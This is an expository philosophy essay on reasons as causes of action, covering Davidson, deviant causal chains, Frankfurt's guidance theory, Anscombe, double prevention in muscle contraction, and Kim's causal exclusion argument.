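A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers Davidson was arguing against, thought that reasons could not be causes in Hume's sense, because Hume's causes are logically independent of their effects. A driver who puts out his arm isn't intentionally signalling a turn unless he wants or intends to signal one. Since the intention is part of what makes the movement intentional signalling, Melden concluded that it can't also be a separate cause of the signalling.

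This confuses events with descriptions of them. A patch of red skin counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun can still cause sunburn. Davidson argued that whether a causal statement is true depends on which events it is about, while whether it is true by definition depends on the words we use for them. He replied similarly to the objection that giving a reason only redescribes the action, so that there is just one event and causation requires two. We can describe a patient's pain as the event that the dentist's drilling caused, but the drilling and the pain are still two events. Annette Baier, then publishing as Annette Stoop, had found similar faults in Melden's argument a year earlier.

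Descriptions also matter in Davidson's account of action. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson counted these as three descriptions of a single event, a movement of the man's body, and concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". The event is intentional when described as flipping a switch or turning on a light, but not when described as alerting a burglar, because the man neither wanted to alert one nor knew that he would.

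Davidson had more trouble with an objection about self-knowledge. People usually know why they are acting without looking for evidence, though they sometimes get it wrong, and how anyone could know about a cause this way is puzzling. He replied that we can sometimes be persuaded of a causal connection without direct inductive evidence. As Speaks says, this does little to explain how such knowledge is possible.

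### The man on the rope

In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson described a case that any causal theory of action has to deal with. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief unnerve him so badly that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. The climber never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

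Yet he had a want and a belief that counted in favour of letting go, and they caused him to let go. The case meets the contact model's requirements if an ordinary action does. The sudden thought that he could let go is an event, and it comes before his grip loosens. An unbroken series of steps runs from that thought through his nerves and muscles to the rope. If energy passes from stage to stage when someone reaches for a cup, it does so here too. The connection between the thought and the loosened grip may even be intelligible. As Di Nucci points out, it is no coincidence that a man with a conscience becomes nervous at the thought of sacrificing his partner, or that a nervous man loses his grip.

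The problem remains if causation is dependence instead of production. In Brewer's version, the climber's releasing her partner causally depends on this belief and desire, because without them she would have kept hold of him. They also pass Woodward's test, since an intervention that removed them would have prevented the fall. On any of these accounts the right mental state caused the right movement, but she did not act for that reason. Brewer's diagnosis is that the belief and desire's being reasons for letting go made no causal difference.

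Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The climber's case is one of basic deviance, because the chain goes wrong before he has acted. In non-basic deviance, it goes wrong afterward. In an example Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. The gunman pulled the trigger intentionally, but he didn't kill his enemy intentionally. Non-basic deviance can also happen inside the agent's body. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, cites Ralf Stoecker's example of a man who tries to cure his nausea with a useless injection. He handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, and this cures him.

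Davidson said that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way" and despaired of explaining what that way is. He thought that conditions strict enough to exclude every deviant chain would amount to a law that whenever they hold, an intentional action of a certain type follows. We could state that law without mentioning causes. But he also held, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains, that no strict laws connect mental events with physical ones. Davidson had accused his opponents of leaving the word "because" unexplained, and Speaks asks whether he ended up in the same position. To some extent he did. He could still say that the desire for a haircut moved Larry and the desire for soda didn't, but he couldn't say what kind of causing makes a desire the reason for which someone acts.

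### What the right way might be

The climber's nervousness comes between his thought and the loosening of his grip, so an obvious repair is to require that nothing come between them. Myles Brand proposed this in 1984, requiring "no causal space" between the mental state and the start of the physiological chain. The intention must directly cause the first bodily step towards the movement, though it need not directly cause the movement itself. This is a very strict form of the contact model's demand for connection.

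John Bishop objected to the requirement that the mental state cause the movement directly, because it may make no more sense to speak of the next cause in a process than of the next point on a line. Keil thinks the requirement excludes too much, since a gap between a mental state and a movement doesn't normally stop the movement from being intentional.

It also excludes too little, because a causal chain can go wrong after the first bodily step. Alfred Mele described versions of the story in which the climber has formed an intention to let go and his brain has begun to carry it out. In one, his brain sends out motor signals that never reach his hand muscles but unnerve him instead. In another, the signals arrive and his fingers begin to move, but this unnerves him, and his nervousness then loosens his grip. Mele held that in neither case does the climber perform the action of dropping his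 partner. Yet in both cases his intention may have directly caused the first motor signals.

Alvin Goldman left the matter to science, since he thought it unfair to expect a philosopher to provide the neurophysiology of how wants lead to actions. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* assesses four recent theories that look for the answer in motor representations, which specify movements in the detail needed to carry them out. Keil objects that someone must decide which causal chains are deviant before a physiologist can look for what they have in common. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effects only in being unwanted, so there is no distinguishing physical property for a chemist to find. Keil may be too pessimistic about the climber, whose loss of control could well have a recognisable physiology.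 His comparison fits the case of the pigs better, since the gunman's nerves and muscles worked perfectly.

Another repair is to require that the effect come about as the agent planned. This excludes the case of the pigs, because the gunman's plan did not include a stampede. In 1994, Mele and Paul Moser included such a condition in a longer definition of intentional action. But plans leave many details open, and Keil compares them to novels in this respect. Flaubert, for example, doesn't tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder. Hardly anything happens exactly as we expect, so if every mismatch counted as deviance, there would be almost no intentional actions.

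Di Nucci argues that adding detail to the plan doesn't rule out accidents. Suppose a gunman plans to kill his victim by shooting him in the chest. The bullet hits its target, but the victim is wearing a bullet-proof vest. The impact knocks him onto a knife, and he dies. We could add that the bullet itself must kill him, but someone could then think of another accident that fits. Even a perfect match isn't enough. In another of Di Nucci's examples, Ian shoots at Jen, and the bullet kills her exactly as he planned, but only because an invisible superhero took control of it halfway and guided it to her. Di Nucci concludes that the superhero killed Jen and Ian did not.

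The climber is also an awkward case for this repair. Letting go of a rope is so simple that he may have had no plan for doing it. As Stoecker remarks, he had no expectations about what would cause his grip to loosen, so none turned out to be false.

Bishop himself proposed in *Natural Agency* (1989) that the movement must be sensitive to the content of the intention, so that if the agent had intended something slightly different, the movement would have differed to match. If the woman at her desk had intended to pick up her cup with her left hand, her left hand would have moved. But if the climber had intended to let the rope out slowly, his fright would probably have loosened his grip anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that his hand would not have adjusted to a stickier rope either, as it would have if he had been letting go on purpose.

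The movement has to match the content of the intention, not merely depend on it. Schlosser, in *Bending it Like Beckham*, defends the related view that mental states must cause actions in virtue of their contents. He had argued that the climber's nervousness interrupts this kind of causation because nervousness has no such content. Di Nucci replies that content matters in this case too, because the climber would have stayed calm and held on if he had only been thinking of having a drink after the climb. That seems right, but it doesn't defeat Bishop's test, because small changes in how the climber intended to let go would not have produced matching changes in his hand.

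Billiard balls are sensitive too, since the path of a struck ball varies with the speed and angle of the ball that hits it. The contact model therefore allows for sensitivity. But the ball's path doesn't depend on what anything is about, and the model gives no reason to expect a movement to depend on what a mental state is about.

In a well-known counterexample to the sensitivity test, a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions from her brain and decides, each time, to stimulate the nerves that will carry them out. The patient's movements match whatever she intends, but it is natural to say that the neurophysiologist is moving her arm. Christopher Peacocke wanted to exclude causal chains that run through another person's intentions. But if an assistant only takes the place of some damaged nerves and passes on the patient's signals faithfully, it is much harder to deny that the patient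 is acting, even though the assistant is also acting intentionally.

Keil raises the different difficulty that Bishop's test concerns what would have happened if the agent had intended something else, whereas Davidson wanted to define action in terms of one event causing another. Someone who uses the test can still say that intentions cause actions, but can no longer tell whether a movement was an action just by tracing the causal chain that led to it.

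### Coasting downhill

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person guides it while it happens, not on what caused it. He called a movement purposive when some mechanism would correct it if something interfered. A person's pupils adjust to the light in this way, but she doesn't guide them, so their movement isn't an action. On this view, the climber's letting go isn't an action either, because he has lost control of his hand when it happens.

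The mechanism doesn't have to correct anything. Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he doesn't intervene, but he is still guiding it because he is ready and able to intervene. We can add a second car, rolling beside it at the same speed, whose steering and brakes have failed without its driver noticing. Gravity moves both cars in the same way, but only the first driver is guiding his car. We couldn't discover this difference by examining only the forces that are actually moving the cars.

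Mele argued that guidance is still causal. The driver could not be satisfied with how the car is moving unless he had some desire or intention about it, and we naturally say that he is coasting because he wants to. Di Nucci replies that we can attribute an intention to coast to the driver, but don't have to. Perhaps he only intends to get home, and lets the car roll since that doesn't get in the way. Jing Zhu has pointed out that even if the driver does intend to coast, the "because" in Mele's explanation might not be causal.

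Di Nucci also draws on Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions. Suppose someone watches a child drown and does nothing. Sartorio argues that he fails to jump in because he didn't form an intention to jump in, not because he formed an intention to stay out. If coasting is a failure to intervene, then perhaps the driver coasts because he hasn't formed an intention to intervene, rather than because of any intention he has.

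These replies work against the claim that an intention to coast must have caused the coasting, but they are less convincing against the broader claim that guidance is causal. If the road turned away from his home, the driver would turn the wheel because he intended to get there. Frankfurt himself described the guiding mechanism as causal, and Di Nucci allows that causal mechanisms may make up guidance and that intentions may play some causal role in it. Guidance requires that the movement would change if it started to go wrong, as in any system with feedback, but it doesn't require an earlier event that starts the movement.

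If being able to intervene is enough for guidance, another problem arises. Suppose the superhero watches Ian's bullet, ready to correct it, but doesn't need to. Di Nucci suggests that Ian and the superhero may then both have guidance over the shot, and that both may have killed Jen intentionally. But the Smart Rock in Hall's example was also ready to intervene, and it didn't break the bottle. We may blame the superhero for not saving Jen, but it is odd to say he killed her. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds problems in recent versions of Frankfurt's view and turns to Elizabeth Anscombe for a better account of how actions differ from mere movements.

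### The man at the pump

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe characterised intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In her example, a man is moving his arms up and down to operate a pump, operating the pump to pump poisoned water into a house, and pumping the water to poison the people inside, whom he wants dead to bring about world peace. His answers to "Why?" set out this order of means and ends, and each thing he is doing is intentional under the description he gives. If he had said that he wasn't aware of pumping water, he would not have been pumping it intentionally.

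This seems to give the right result for the climber without a clause about the right kind of cause. If someone asked him why he was letting go, he could say he was frightened, but he couldn't say what he was letting go for. His grip loosened as a result of his wish to be rid of the other man, not as a means of getting rid of him. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that some philosophers think rivals of the causal theory have problems similar to deviance.

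Anscombe also said that the man's practical knowledge, his knowledge of what he is doing, is "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she took from Aquinas. She meant, at least in part, that this knowledge is a formal cause in Aristotle's sense. It makes his action the action it is, much as a two-to-one ratio makes an interval an octave. It also sets a standard for the action, so if what he does fails to match it, the mistake is in what he does. Scholars disagree about whether Anscombe thought this knowledge was also an efficient cause.

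Michael Thompson, in *Life and Action* (2008), argued that the most basic way to give a reason for an action is to mention another action, as when someone says, "I am moving my hands because I am pumping water." The pumping is a larger action still going on, and moving the hands is part of it rather than the effect of an earlier event. Similarly, when someone buys milk, melts butter and breaks eggs, we can explain each step by saying that she is making an omelette. Thompson and others think the divisions we make between intending, preparing and doing in such a process are largely arbitrary. A causal theorist can more easily overlook this by concentrating, as Davidson often did, on quick and completed actions such as flicking a switch. Explaining a step by the larger action doesn't meet the requirement of a prior event, and it doesn't rely on transfer.

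Causalists can accept all this as an account of how actions are organised and still ask Davidson's question about Larry. Going to the barber is a means of getting both a haircut and cream soda, and both ends fit the order of means and ends equally well, but he is going for only one of them. Larry can probably tell us which, and an Anscombean may say that he knows it without observation. A causalist will ask what makes his answer true, especially since people are sometimes mistaken about their reasons.

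Some philosophers who explain actions by their goals have tried to answer this without appealing to causes. Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon discuss Mary, who eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. She would still have eaten it if it hadn't been delicious, but not if it hadn't been healthy, so she ate it for her health. In their view, these facts come from the goal-directed structure of the action, not from causal relations between her mental states and her movements. On Woodward's definition, however, Mary's belief that asparagus is healthy is a cause of her eating it if an intervention on that belief would change whether she eats it.

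Backups cause trouble for the test that worked for Mary, as they did for simple dependence. If Larry would have gone to Gus for cream soda had he not wanted a haircut, the test fails to show that he went for the haircut. A causalist can appeal to production instead, by saying that only the process that began with the desire for a haircut led to the trip. But Keil complains that Davidson never showed how to identify the effective reason in the physical world. Davidson picked the reason that gave the most plausible explanation and called it the cause. Even tracing the process might not reveal Larry's reason. An investigator who traced the climber's loosened grip back to his wish to be rid of his partner would have found what caused it, but not a reason for which he let go.

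## The nerve signal that contracts a muscle: causing something by removing an obstacle

We might trace a movement back through muscle and nerve to find the process that produced it. Jaegwon Kim thought people could act only if there was such a process. He wrote in a 2007 chapter that "agency requires the productive/generative conception of causation" (quoted in Raatikainen 2018, *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*). On this conception, a mental state must bring about its effect through a continuous process, with a real connection between the two that consists of such things as energy flow and momentum transfer. Kim didn't think it was enough for people's movements to depend on their beliefs and desires. In an endnote, he said he had in mind Salmon and Dowe's conserved-quantity theory.

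This is the contact model's demand for connection and transfer, restated in terms of modern physics. Kim adopted it late. Raatikainen shows that in 1993 Kim still took one event to cause another when a causal law makes the first sufficient for the second. In *Kim's dilemma*, Russo (2016) reports two of Kim's arguments against treating dependence as enough for causation. The first is that a statement about what would have happened needs something to make it true, and a theory that only asserts such statements leaves that out. The second is that dependence can't separate real causes from things that merely accompany an effect.

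### From the nerve to the fibre

In *Causation by Disconnection*, Schaffer (2000) argued that some causes have no physical connection to their effects. One of his examples is muscle contraction, which moves the arm whenever someone reaches for a cup.

A muscle fibre contains overlapping filaments of two proteins, actin and myosin. It shortens when small heads on the myosin bind to the actin and pull. In a resting fibre the heads can't bind, because strands of a third protein, tropomyosin, lie along the actin and cover the binding sites.

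1. An impulse reaches the end of a motor nerve, which releases a chemical, acetylcholine, onto the fibre. This starts an electrical impulse in the fibre's own membrane.
2. The impulse opens channels in a store inside the fibre, and calcium floods out.
3. The calcium binds to troponin, a protein attached to the tropomyosin.
4. The troponin changes shape, and the tropomyosin moves off the binding sites.
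5. The myosin heads bind to the actin and pull it along, and the fibre contracts.

The energy for the pull comes from ATP, the cell's fuel, not from the nerve or the calcium. Each myosin head has already split a molecule of ATP and is primed like a set mousetrap. In the 1960s Setsuro Ebashi and other biochemists found that, without the two regulating proteins, actin and myosin interact with or without calcium, as long as there is ATP. So the fibre needs calcium only because those proteins are in the way. After death, calcium leaks into the fibres and the heads bind without any signal from a nerve. The body stiffens because there is no fresh ATP to make them let go.

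Philosophers call this structure double prevention. The calcium prevents the tropomyosin from preventing the contraction. Schaffer's best-known illustration is a gun, which *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow 2023) describes in detail. When the gun is cocked, a catch called the sear holds back a coiled spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way, and the spring uncoils and drives the striker into the cartridge. The spring's energy comes from cocking the gun, not from pulling the trigger. Yet hardly anyone would deny that pulling the trigger causes the gun to fire.

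A fatal shooting can involve three causes that work by removing an obstacle. The gunman's nerves remove what was keeping his finger muscles from contracting, the trigger releases the spring, and the bullet stops the heart that was keeping the victim's brain alive by supplying it with oxygen. If removing an obstacle never counted as causing, the gunman would have caused neither the shot nor the death.

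### From the fibre back to the brain

All voluntary muscles work this way, so the argument applies to speaking and glancing sideways as much as to reaching. Kim could escape it if mental states moved limbs by a route that bypassed the nerves. Russo thinks the disease ALS is strong evidence against this. As their motor neurons die, patients lose the power to move at will, which would be surprising if their intentions didn't work through those neurons. Kim had also ruled out such a route. In a 1984 passage quoted in Russo's *A Defense of Nonreductive Mental Causation* (2013), he wrote that if a pain makes someone pull back a hand, it must do so through "the usual physiological causal path", which includes the calcium and the tropomyosin. Russo concludes that Kim must give up either mental causation or the claim that causation is production.

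Kim might instead say that a mental state produces something earlier, such as an effort to move, and that the movement only depends on the effort. But then, as Russo remarks, our beliefs and desires would cause us to try to bake a cake, but not to bake it. Davidson held that everything after the bodily movement is up to nature, but on this proposal the movement itself would be up to nature too.

The retreat also assumes that causes inside the brain work by production, and some of them seem not to. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help select which movement a person or animal makes. At rest, many of their output neurons fire steadily and inhibit the motor centres they reach. In the 1980s, Okihide Hikosaka and Robert Wurtz recorded from such neurons, in a region called the substantia nigra, in monkeys trained to look at targets. The cells fired rapidly while the eyes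 were still and paused just before the eyes jumped to a target. The pause lifted the inhibition on the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that drives these eye movements. When the experimenters silenced the cells with a drug, the monkeys made eye movements they couldn't suppress.

The pause occurs because neurons further upstream inhibit the inhibiting cells, which is another case of double prevention. The pause is only part of the cause of the eye movement, since the colliculus also receives excitatory signals from the cortex. The evidence on arm movements is less clear, because many output neurons of the basal ganglia fire faster during a reach instead of pausing. So the eye movements don't show that the brain chooses actions only by removing inhibition. But excitation isn't quite like a push either. A nerve impulse travels because each stretch of membrane opens channels in the next,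 which lets through charged particles that the cell had already pumped into place.

### Whether a release is a cause

Jerrold Aronson had already considered a released catch in *On the Grammar of "Cause"* (1971). A catch holds a stretched spring with a weight attached, and when someone releases the catch, the weight accelerates at once. Aronson denied that the release causes the acceleration, because it transfers nothing to the weight. His position is consistent, and someone interested only in the physics of springs could accept it. Kim can't, because the same reasoning implies that no nerve signal ever causes a contraction, and he wanted production in order to secure agency.

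A defender of transfer might say that a small transfer of energy is enough. When the calcium binds, the troponin changes shape and the tropomyosin moves, so some energy is transferred. But neighbouring molecules in a warm muscle exchange energy constantly, so if any exchange is enough, far too many things count as causes of the contraction. If only the energy that does the pulling counts, that energy came through ATP from what the person ate, so her breakfast would qualify as a cause of her arm rising more readily than her intention would.

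Dowe accepts that the conserved-quantity theory excludes these cases and tries to make this less alarming. In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, he calls them "quasi-causation". On his definition, A prevents B when A interacts with a process that would have led to B if A had not occurred. In the muscle, calcium acts on the regulating proteins and myosin pulls the actin. Both are genuine causation, but they are linked only by the fact that the sites would have stayed covered without the calcium. Dowe describes quasi-causation as "essentially the mere possibility of genuine causation".

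Dowe knows this sounds wrong for some cases. Holding a woman's head under water seems clearly to cause her death, yet it kills her by keeping oxygen from her, so by his definition it is quasi-causation. But he thinks our intuitions about such cases are too inconsistent to settle anything. Few people would say that a man caused the death of some penguins by failing to fly to the Antarctic and stop a shark, although the penguins' survival depended on him in the same way. Dowe also points out that we often can't tell whether a process runs through an absence, and that for practical purposes we needn't care. Quasi-causes can be means to an end, make what follows more likely, explain it, and arguably carry moral responsibility as causes do.

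This last point is awkward for Kim. If quasi-causation is good enough for planning, explaining and blaming, it is hard to see what an agent would lack if she only quasi-caused her arm to move. Dowe himself says that the distinction becomes important only in metaphysics. He can still defend the theory that causes are connected to their effects, but he cannot use Kim's argument that we need such causes in order to act. *Turning Negative Causation Back to Positive*, by Fazekas and Kampis, reports Schaffer's objection that people who sense a difference between the two kinds of case are already assuming that causes must be connected to their effects.

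Fazekas and Kampis try to save physical connection in another way. They argue that some talk of absences is shorthand for something positive. Physicists speak of an "electron hole" as if it were a particle, but they could say the same thing, at greater length, by describing the remaining electrons. Other negative claims come from comparing two scenarios. If John catches a billiard ball on its way to the pocket, we may say that he caused it not to score. We are comparing what happened with what would have happened if he had left the ball alone, and each scenario by itself contains only ordinary contact.

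We can apply their method to the muscle by comparing two stories. In one, the calcium stays in its store and the tropomyosin covers the binding sites. In the other, the calcium arrives, the tropomyosin moves, and the myosin heads bind and pull. Neither story treats an absence as a cause. However, on their account, a claim that we get only by comparing stories doesn't express genuine causation. If "the nerve signal made the muscle contract" is such a claim, they can still hold that causes must be physically connected to their effects, but they can't count the nerve signal as a cause of the contraction. If it is shorthand instead, they need a positive event that leads from the calcium to the pull. Russo considers a candidate, an actual change in the fibre without which the myosin would not have bound. He lists five respects in which it behaves like a cause, none of which is a transfer of energy: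 the binding depends on it, it makes the binding more likely, and someone could use it to control, predict or explain the binding.

### The pilot who never took part

Those who think double prevention is causation also face a difficulty, which comes from another of Hall's examples. Billy is flying a bomber to destroy an enemy target. The enemy's radar has spotted him, and the enemy is about to order Newt, a fighter pilot on patrol, to shoot him down. Before the order goes out, Newt's plane malfunctions and explodes, and Billy destroys the target. The destruction depends on the malfunction, since otherwise Newt would have stopped Billy. But it is odd to call the malfunction a cause of the destruction, because neither Newt nor any debris from his plane came near the target.

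Skow answers that only some double prevention is causation. The sear was already holding back the spring when the trigger moved the sear, whereas Newt never held Billy back. Skow counts the gun case, which he calls "interrupting" double prevention, as causation, but not the pilot case, which he calls "blocking." He tests the distinction on other examples. If two pillars lean against each other and someone shoves one away, the shove causes the other to fall. But if heavy rain in April keeps lightning from burning a forest in May, and lightning burns it in June, the rain didn't cause the June fire, even though without the rain there would have been nothing left to burn.

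The calcium is a cause by this test, because the tropomyosin had been covering the binding sites for as long as the fibre was at rest. Whatever lifts a standing inhibition in the basal ganglia is a cause too. Skow also uses the distinction to answer three general arguments against counting double prevention as causation.

- Hall argued that double prevention lets a cause act from far away, with no chain of neighbouring events leading to the effect. That is true of Newt's plane, but the sear touches the spring.
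- Hall also argued that it breaks the rule that a cause of a cause is a cause. Suppose Suzy drops a branch above a bottle, and Billy runs to catch it but trips. His running caused the trip, and without the trip the bottle would have survived, yet his running didn't break the bottle. Skow replies that examples like this work only when the rescuer never gets as far as holding anything back.
- Dowe and others object that the chain must pass through an omission. Skow answers that when the sear stops pushing on the spring, something changes, and a change is a positive event.

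If Skow is right, the muscle example meets the contact model's requirement of connection but not its requirement of transfer. Every step takes place right beside the next, and the obstacle lies directly on the sites it covers. "Disconnection" is therefore a misleading name for what happens in the fibre, though perhaps not for what happened to Newt. Skow admits he hasn't proved that interrupting must always be local, and his case for the distinction relies heavily on judgments about examples, which Dowe distrusts. But the distinction fits the physiology well, and accepting it doesn't require denying that triggers fire guns.

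### Loewer's reply to Kim

Barry Loewer answered Kim in the same 2007 collection with an argument that doesn't depend on muscles. He held that fundamental physics contains no production of the kind Kim was asking for. Bertrand Russell had made a similar point early in the twentieth century. The basic laws relate the whole state of a system at one time to its state at another, and they don't pick out one local event as the producer of the next. Using them to calculate how an arm moves from the state of the world one second earlier would require information about everything close enough for light to reach the arm in that second, which includes the entire earth. Someone's intention, or the firing of a few neurons, is a tiny part of that.

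Kim's talk of energy flow has a basis in ordinary physics, where energy gets from one place to another only by crossing the space between. But the equations for the flow don't identify any part of it as a cause, and the energy that reaches the arm muscle comes from food. Loewer therefore used the laws of physics for a different purpose. According to Russo, he held that the fundamental physical laws and facts make it true that a person wouldn't have moved if she hadn't wanted to. This answers Kim's complaint that theories of dependence leave such truths unexplained. Loewer also denied that these theories have trouble telling causes from mere accompaniments.

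Cases with a backup, such as the colleague who would have asked for the cup, still support Kim's view, because we naturally ask which process actually moved the woman's hand. To answer, we have to follow the process through the muscle, where one step is the removal of an obstacle. Schaffer concluded that connections alone are not enough for a theory of causation, but that a theory could combine them with the kind of conditions Hume's followers prefer.

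### A desire that holds back another desire

Sophie Gibb, a philosopher at Durham who defends dualism, holds that the mind's only role in moving the body is double prevention. David Papineau argued from the conservation laws that non-physical mental events couldn't affect a body. Gibb replies in *Physical Determinability* that his argument depends on an unstated premise that something non-physical could help determine a physical effect only by changing the amount of energy or momentum in a system or redistributing it.

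Gibb's counterexample is a woman called Kate, who wants to keep still but wants even more to brush a hair from her eye. One neuron makes a second fire, and the second is disposed to make her arm rise. Her desire to keep still would have prevented the arm from rising, but her stronger desire to raise it blocks the weaker one. The neurons supply all the energy. The stronger desire acts only on the weaker one, so it neither adds energy to Kate's body nor moves energy around within it. Yet according to Gibb, Kate's arm would not have risen without the stronger desire.

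Gibb and Schaffer rely on the same structure, but Schaffer counts double preventers as causes, while Gibb calls them "enabling" events, which are relevant to an effect without causing it. She does so because she accepts the powers theory of causation, on which things cause an effect by exercising their powers together. When a vase breaks on a floor, for example, the vase exercises its fragility and the floor its hardness. An absence has no powers, so no chain of causes can run through one. The theory also allows one desire to suppress another without transferring energy to it. A reader who thinks that all causation transfers energy will find this suppression as mysterious as the original problem, and Gibb grants that her model is incompatible with that view.

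The model also assumes that the desire to keep still has a power to stop a neuron from moving an arm. If it ever used that power, a mental event would be interfering in the physical world after all. Gibb answers that it never does, because the neural events that lead to the movement also bring about the stronger desire, always in time. *Powers, Double Prevention and Mental Causation* (2016) objects that this requires an implausible pre-ordained harmony between the two kinds of desire. Gibb's answer also makes it harder to say what Kate's stronger desire contributes. To test whether her arm would have stayed down without it, we have to imagine the neurons firing without the desire, which Gibb believes the laws of nature rule out.

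Buckareff and Hawkins, in *Emergent Mental Properties are Not Just Double-Preventers*, defend Gibb against some other objections but find her account incomplete, because in some cases there is no obstacle for a mental state to remove. Kate's wish to keep still had to be overruled before she could move. The woman at her desk may have had no such wish when she reached for her coffee, and in that case Gibb's model gives her desire for the coffee no role in her reaching for it.

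## An intention to reach and the neurons that realise it: which one causes the movement?

Few philosophers share Gibb's dualism. Most think that something in the brain realises a wish for coffee, so they don't have to explain why events in a separate mind always match the activity of neurons. But if the firing of certain neurons realises the wish and is enough to move the hand, it is hard to see what the wish itself contributes to the movement.

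The problem would disappear if the intention were identical with the neural activity. Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart proposed in the late 1950s that mental states are brain states. According to Raatikainen, part of their reason was that mental states distinct from brain states would be "nomological danglers", outside the laws that explain behaviour. In 1967 Hilary Putnam objected that creatures with very different bodies can be in the same mental state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of hunger for fish, which people and sharks share although different neural activity realises it in each. If hunger were identical with a certain activity in human brains, sharks could never be hungry. The neural activity can also differ within one person over time. Jennie, for example, has believed since she was three that Cheerios are yummy,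 though the activity behind that belief has changed a little.

Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Because of it, many became nonreductive physicalists, who hold that mental properties are distinct from physical ones but depend on them completely. They call this dependence supervenience, meaning that nothing can change mentally without also changing physically. The same encyclopedia entry compares this to a dot-matrix picture of the Mona Lisa, where the dots on the page determine that the picture appears. Nonreductive physicalists also believe that mental properties have effects, but their critics argue that they aren't entitled to this belief.

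### Five premises that can't all be true

Norman Malcolm gave the exclusion argument its modern form in 1968, and Kim developed it over several decades. The argument shows that five plausible claims conflict.

1. Mental properties are distinct from physical properties.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Mental properties have physical effects.
4. Physical effects are not systematically caused twice over.
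5. No effect has more than one sufficient cause, unless it is caused twice over.

Suppose a woman's wish for coffee makes her hand move, as the third premise allows. The movement also has a sufficient physical cause (second premise), and the obvious candidate is the neural activity that realises the wish. The wish and that activity are distinct (first premise), so the movement has two causes, which makes it "overdetermined", or caused twice over (fifth premise). The same reasoning makes everything anyone does on purpose overdetermined, which contradicts the fourth premise.

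This reasoning has a small gap, since the wish might be a cause without being a sufficient one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim closes the gap by reading the fifth premise more strictly. On that reading, an effect with one sufficient cause has no other cause, sufficient or partial, unless the effect is overdetermined.

The second premise rests largely on evidence from physics and physiology. When scientists have traced a movement back through muscle and nerve, they have not needed anything non-physical to explain a step. The second premise allows for a mental cause to contribute as well, which is why the argument needs the other premises. An argument from evolution supports the third premise. Animals generally inherit traits that help them survive, and hunger could hardly help an animal survive if it never made the animal eat.

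The standard example of overdetermination is a firing squad whose members all shoot at once. Each member acts independently and would have killed the prisoner alone, so it would be a strange coincidence if something like this happened whenever anyone reached for a cup. A wish and the neurons that realise it aren't independent, because nobody can remove the wish and leave the neurons as they were to see whether the hand still moves. So if both cause the movement, this is not the kind of overdetermination that made the fourth premise plausible.

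This also weakens the fifth premise, which Kim thought was "virtually an analytic truth", or true by definition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gus steps on Lilian's toe. Gus and his foot both cause her discomfort, yet nobody thinks that they compete or that the discomfort has been caused twice. The premise is convincing for two separate causes, such as a lit match and a bolt of lightning that burn down the same house, but much less so when one cause includes the other or determines whether the other is present.

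The five claims conflict, so everyone has to reject one. Malcolm rejected the third and concluded that reasons can't cause actions. Kim argued for rejecting the first. Dualists who believe the mind intervenes in the brain reject the second, and nonreductive physicalists usually reject the fifth.

### Reading a reach from a monkey's brain

Woodward (2008), in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, brought an experiment by Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech into this debate. They recorded from single neurons in the parietal reach region of monkeys' brains. Neurons there encode the plan to reach for a target, such as a piece of fruit in a certain place, while neurons elsewhere encode how the limb should move to get there. Andersen's group wrote a program that matched patterns of firing with the monkeys' intentions. With eight possible targets, the program correctly predicted where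 a monkey would reach in 67.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The group hoped to build artificial limbs that paralysed people could control by intending to move them.

In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies use this case to work out what caused a given reach. The program relied on each neuron's average firing rate, in spikes per second. Very different sequences of spikes can have the same average, so many detailed firing patterns can realise one intention. Call the monkey's intention I₁, the reach A₁, and the exact firing pattern on this occasion N₁₁. N₁₁ is enough to bring about A₁, and I₁ supervenes on N₁₁. By the exclusion principle, N₁₁ caused the reach and I₁ did not.

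A much simplified example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose that three neurons encode the intention. If they fire at least ten times in total in a tenth of a second, the monkey intends to reach for the fruit, and it reaches. Otherwise, it has no such intention and its hand stays still.

| Pattern | Spikes from each neuron | Total | Intention to reach? | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁₁ | 6, 4, 2 | 12 | yes | reach |
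| N₁₂ | 5, 4, 2 | 11 | yes | reach |
| N₁₃ | 2, 5, 5 | 12 | yes | reach |
| N₀₁ | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | no | none |

Suppose N₁₁ occurs and the monkey reaches. If N₁₁ had not occurred, a very similar pattern would most likely have occurred instead, such as N₁₂, in which one neuron fires one time fewer, and the monkey would still have reached. But if the monkey had not intended to reach, the neurons would have fired fewer than ten times in total, and it would not have reached. The reach therefore depends on the intention but not on the exact pattern.

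Stephen Yablo had made the same point in 1992 with a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. Someone shows her a crimson target and she pecks. Since crimson is enough to make her peck, and everything crimson is red, the exclusion principle implies that the target's being crimson caused the peck and its being red did not. But this would wrongly suggest that she wouldn't peck at scarlet. Yablo concluded that a cause must be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to account for it and no more.

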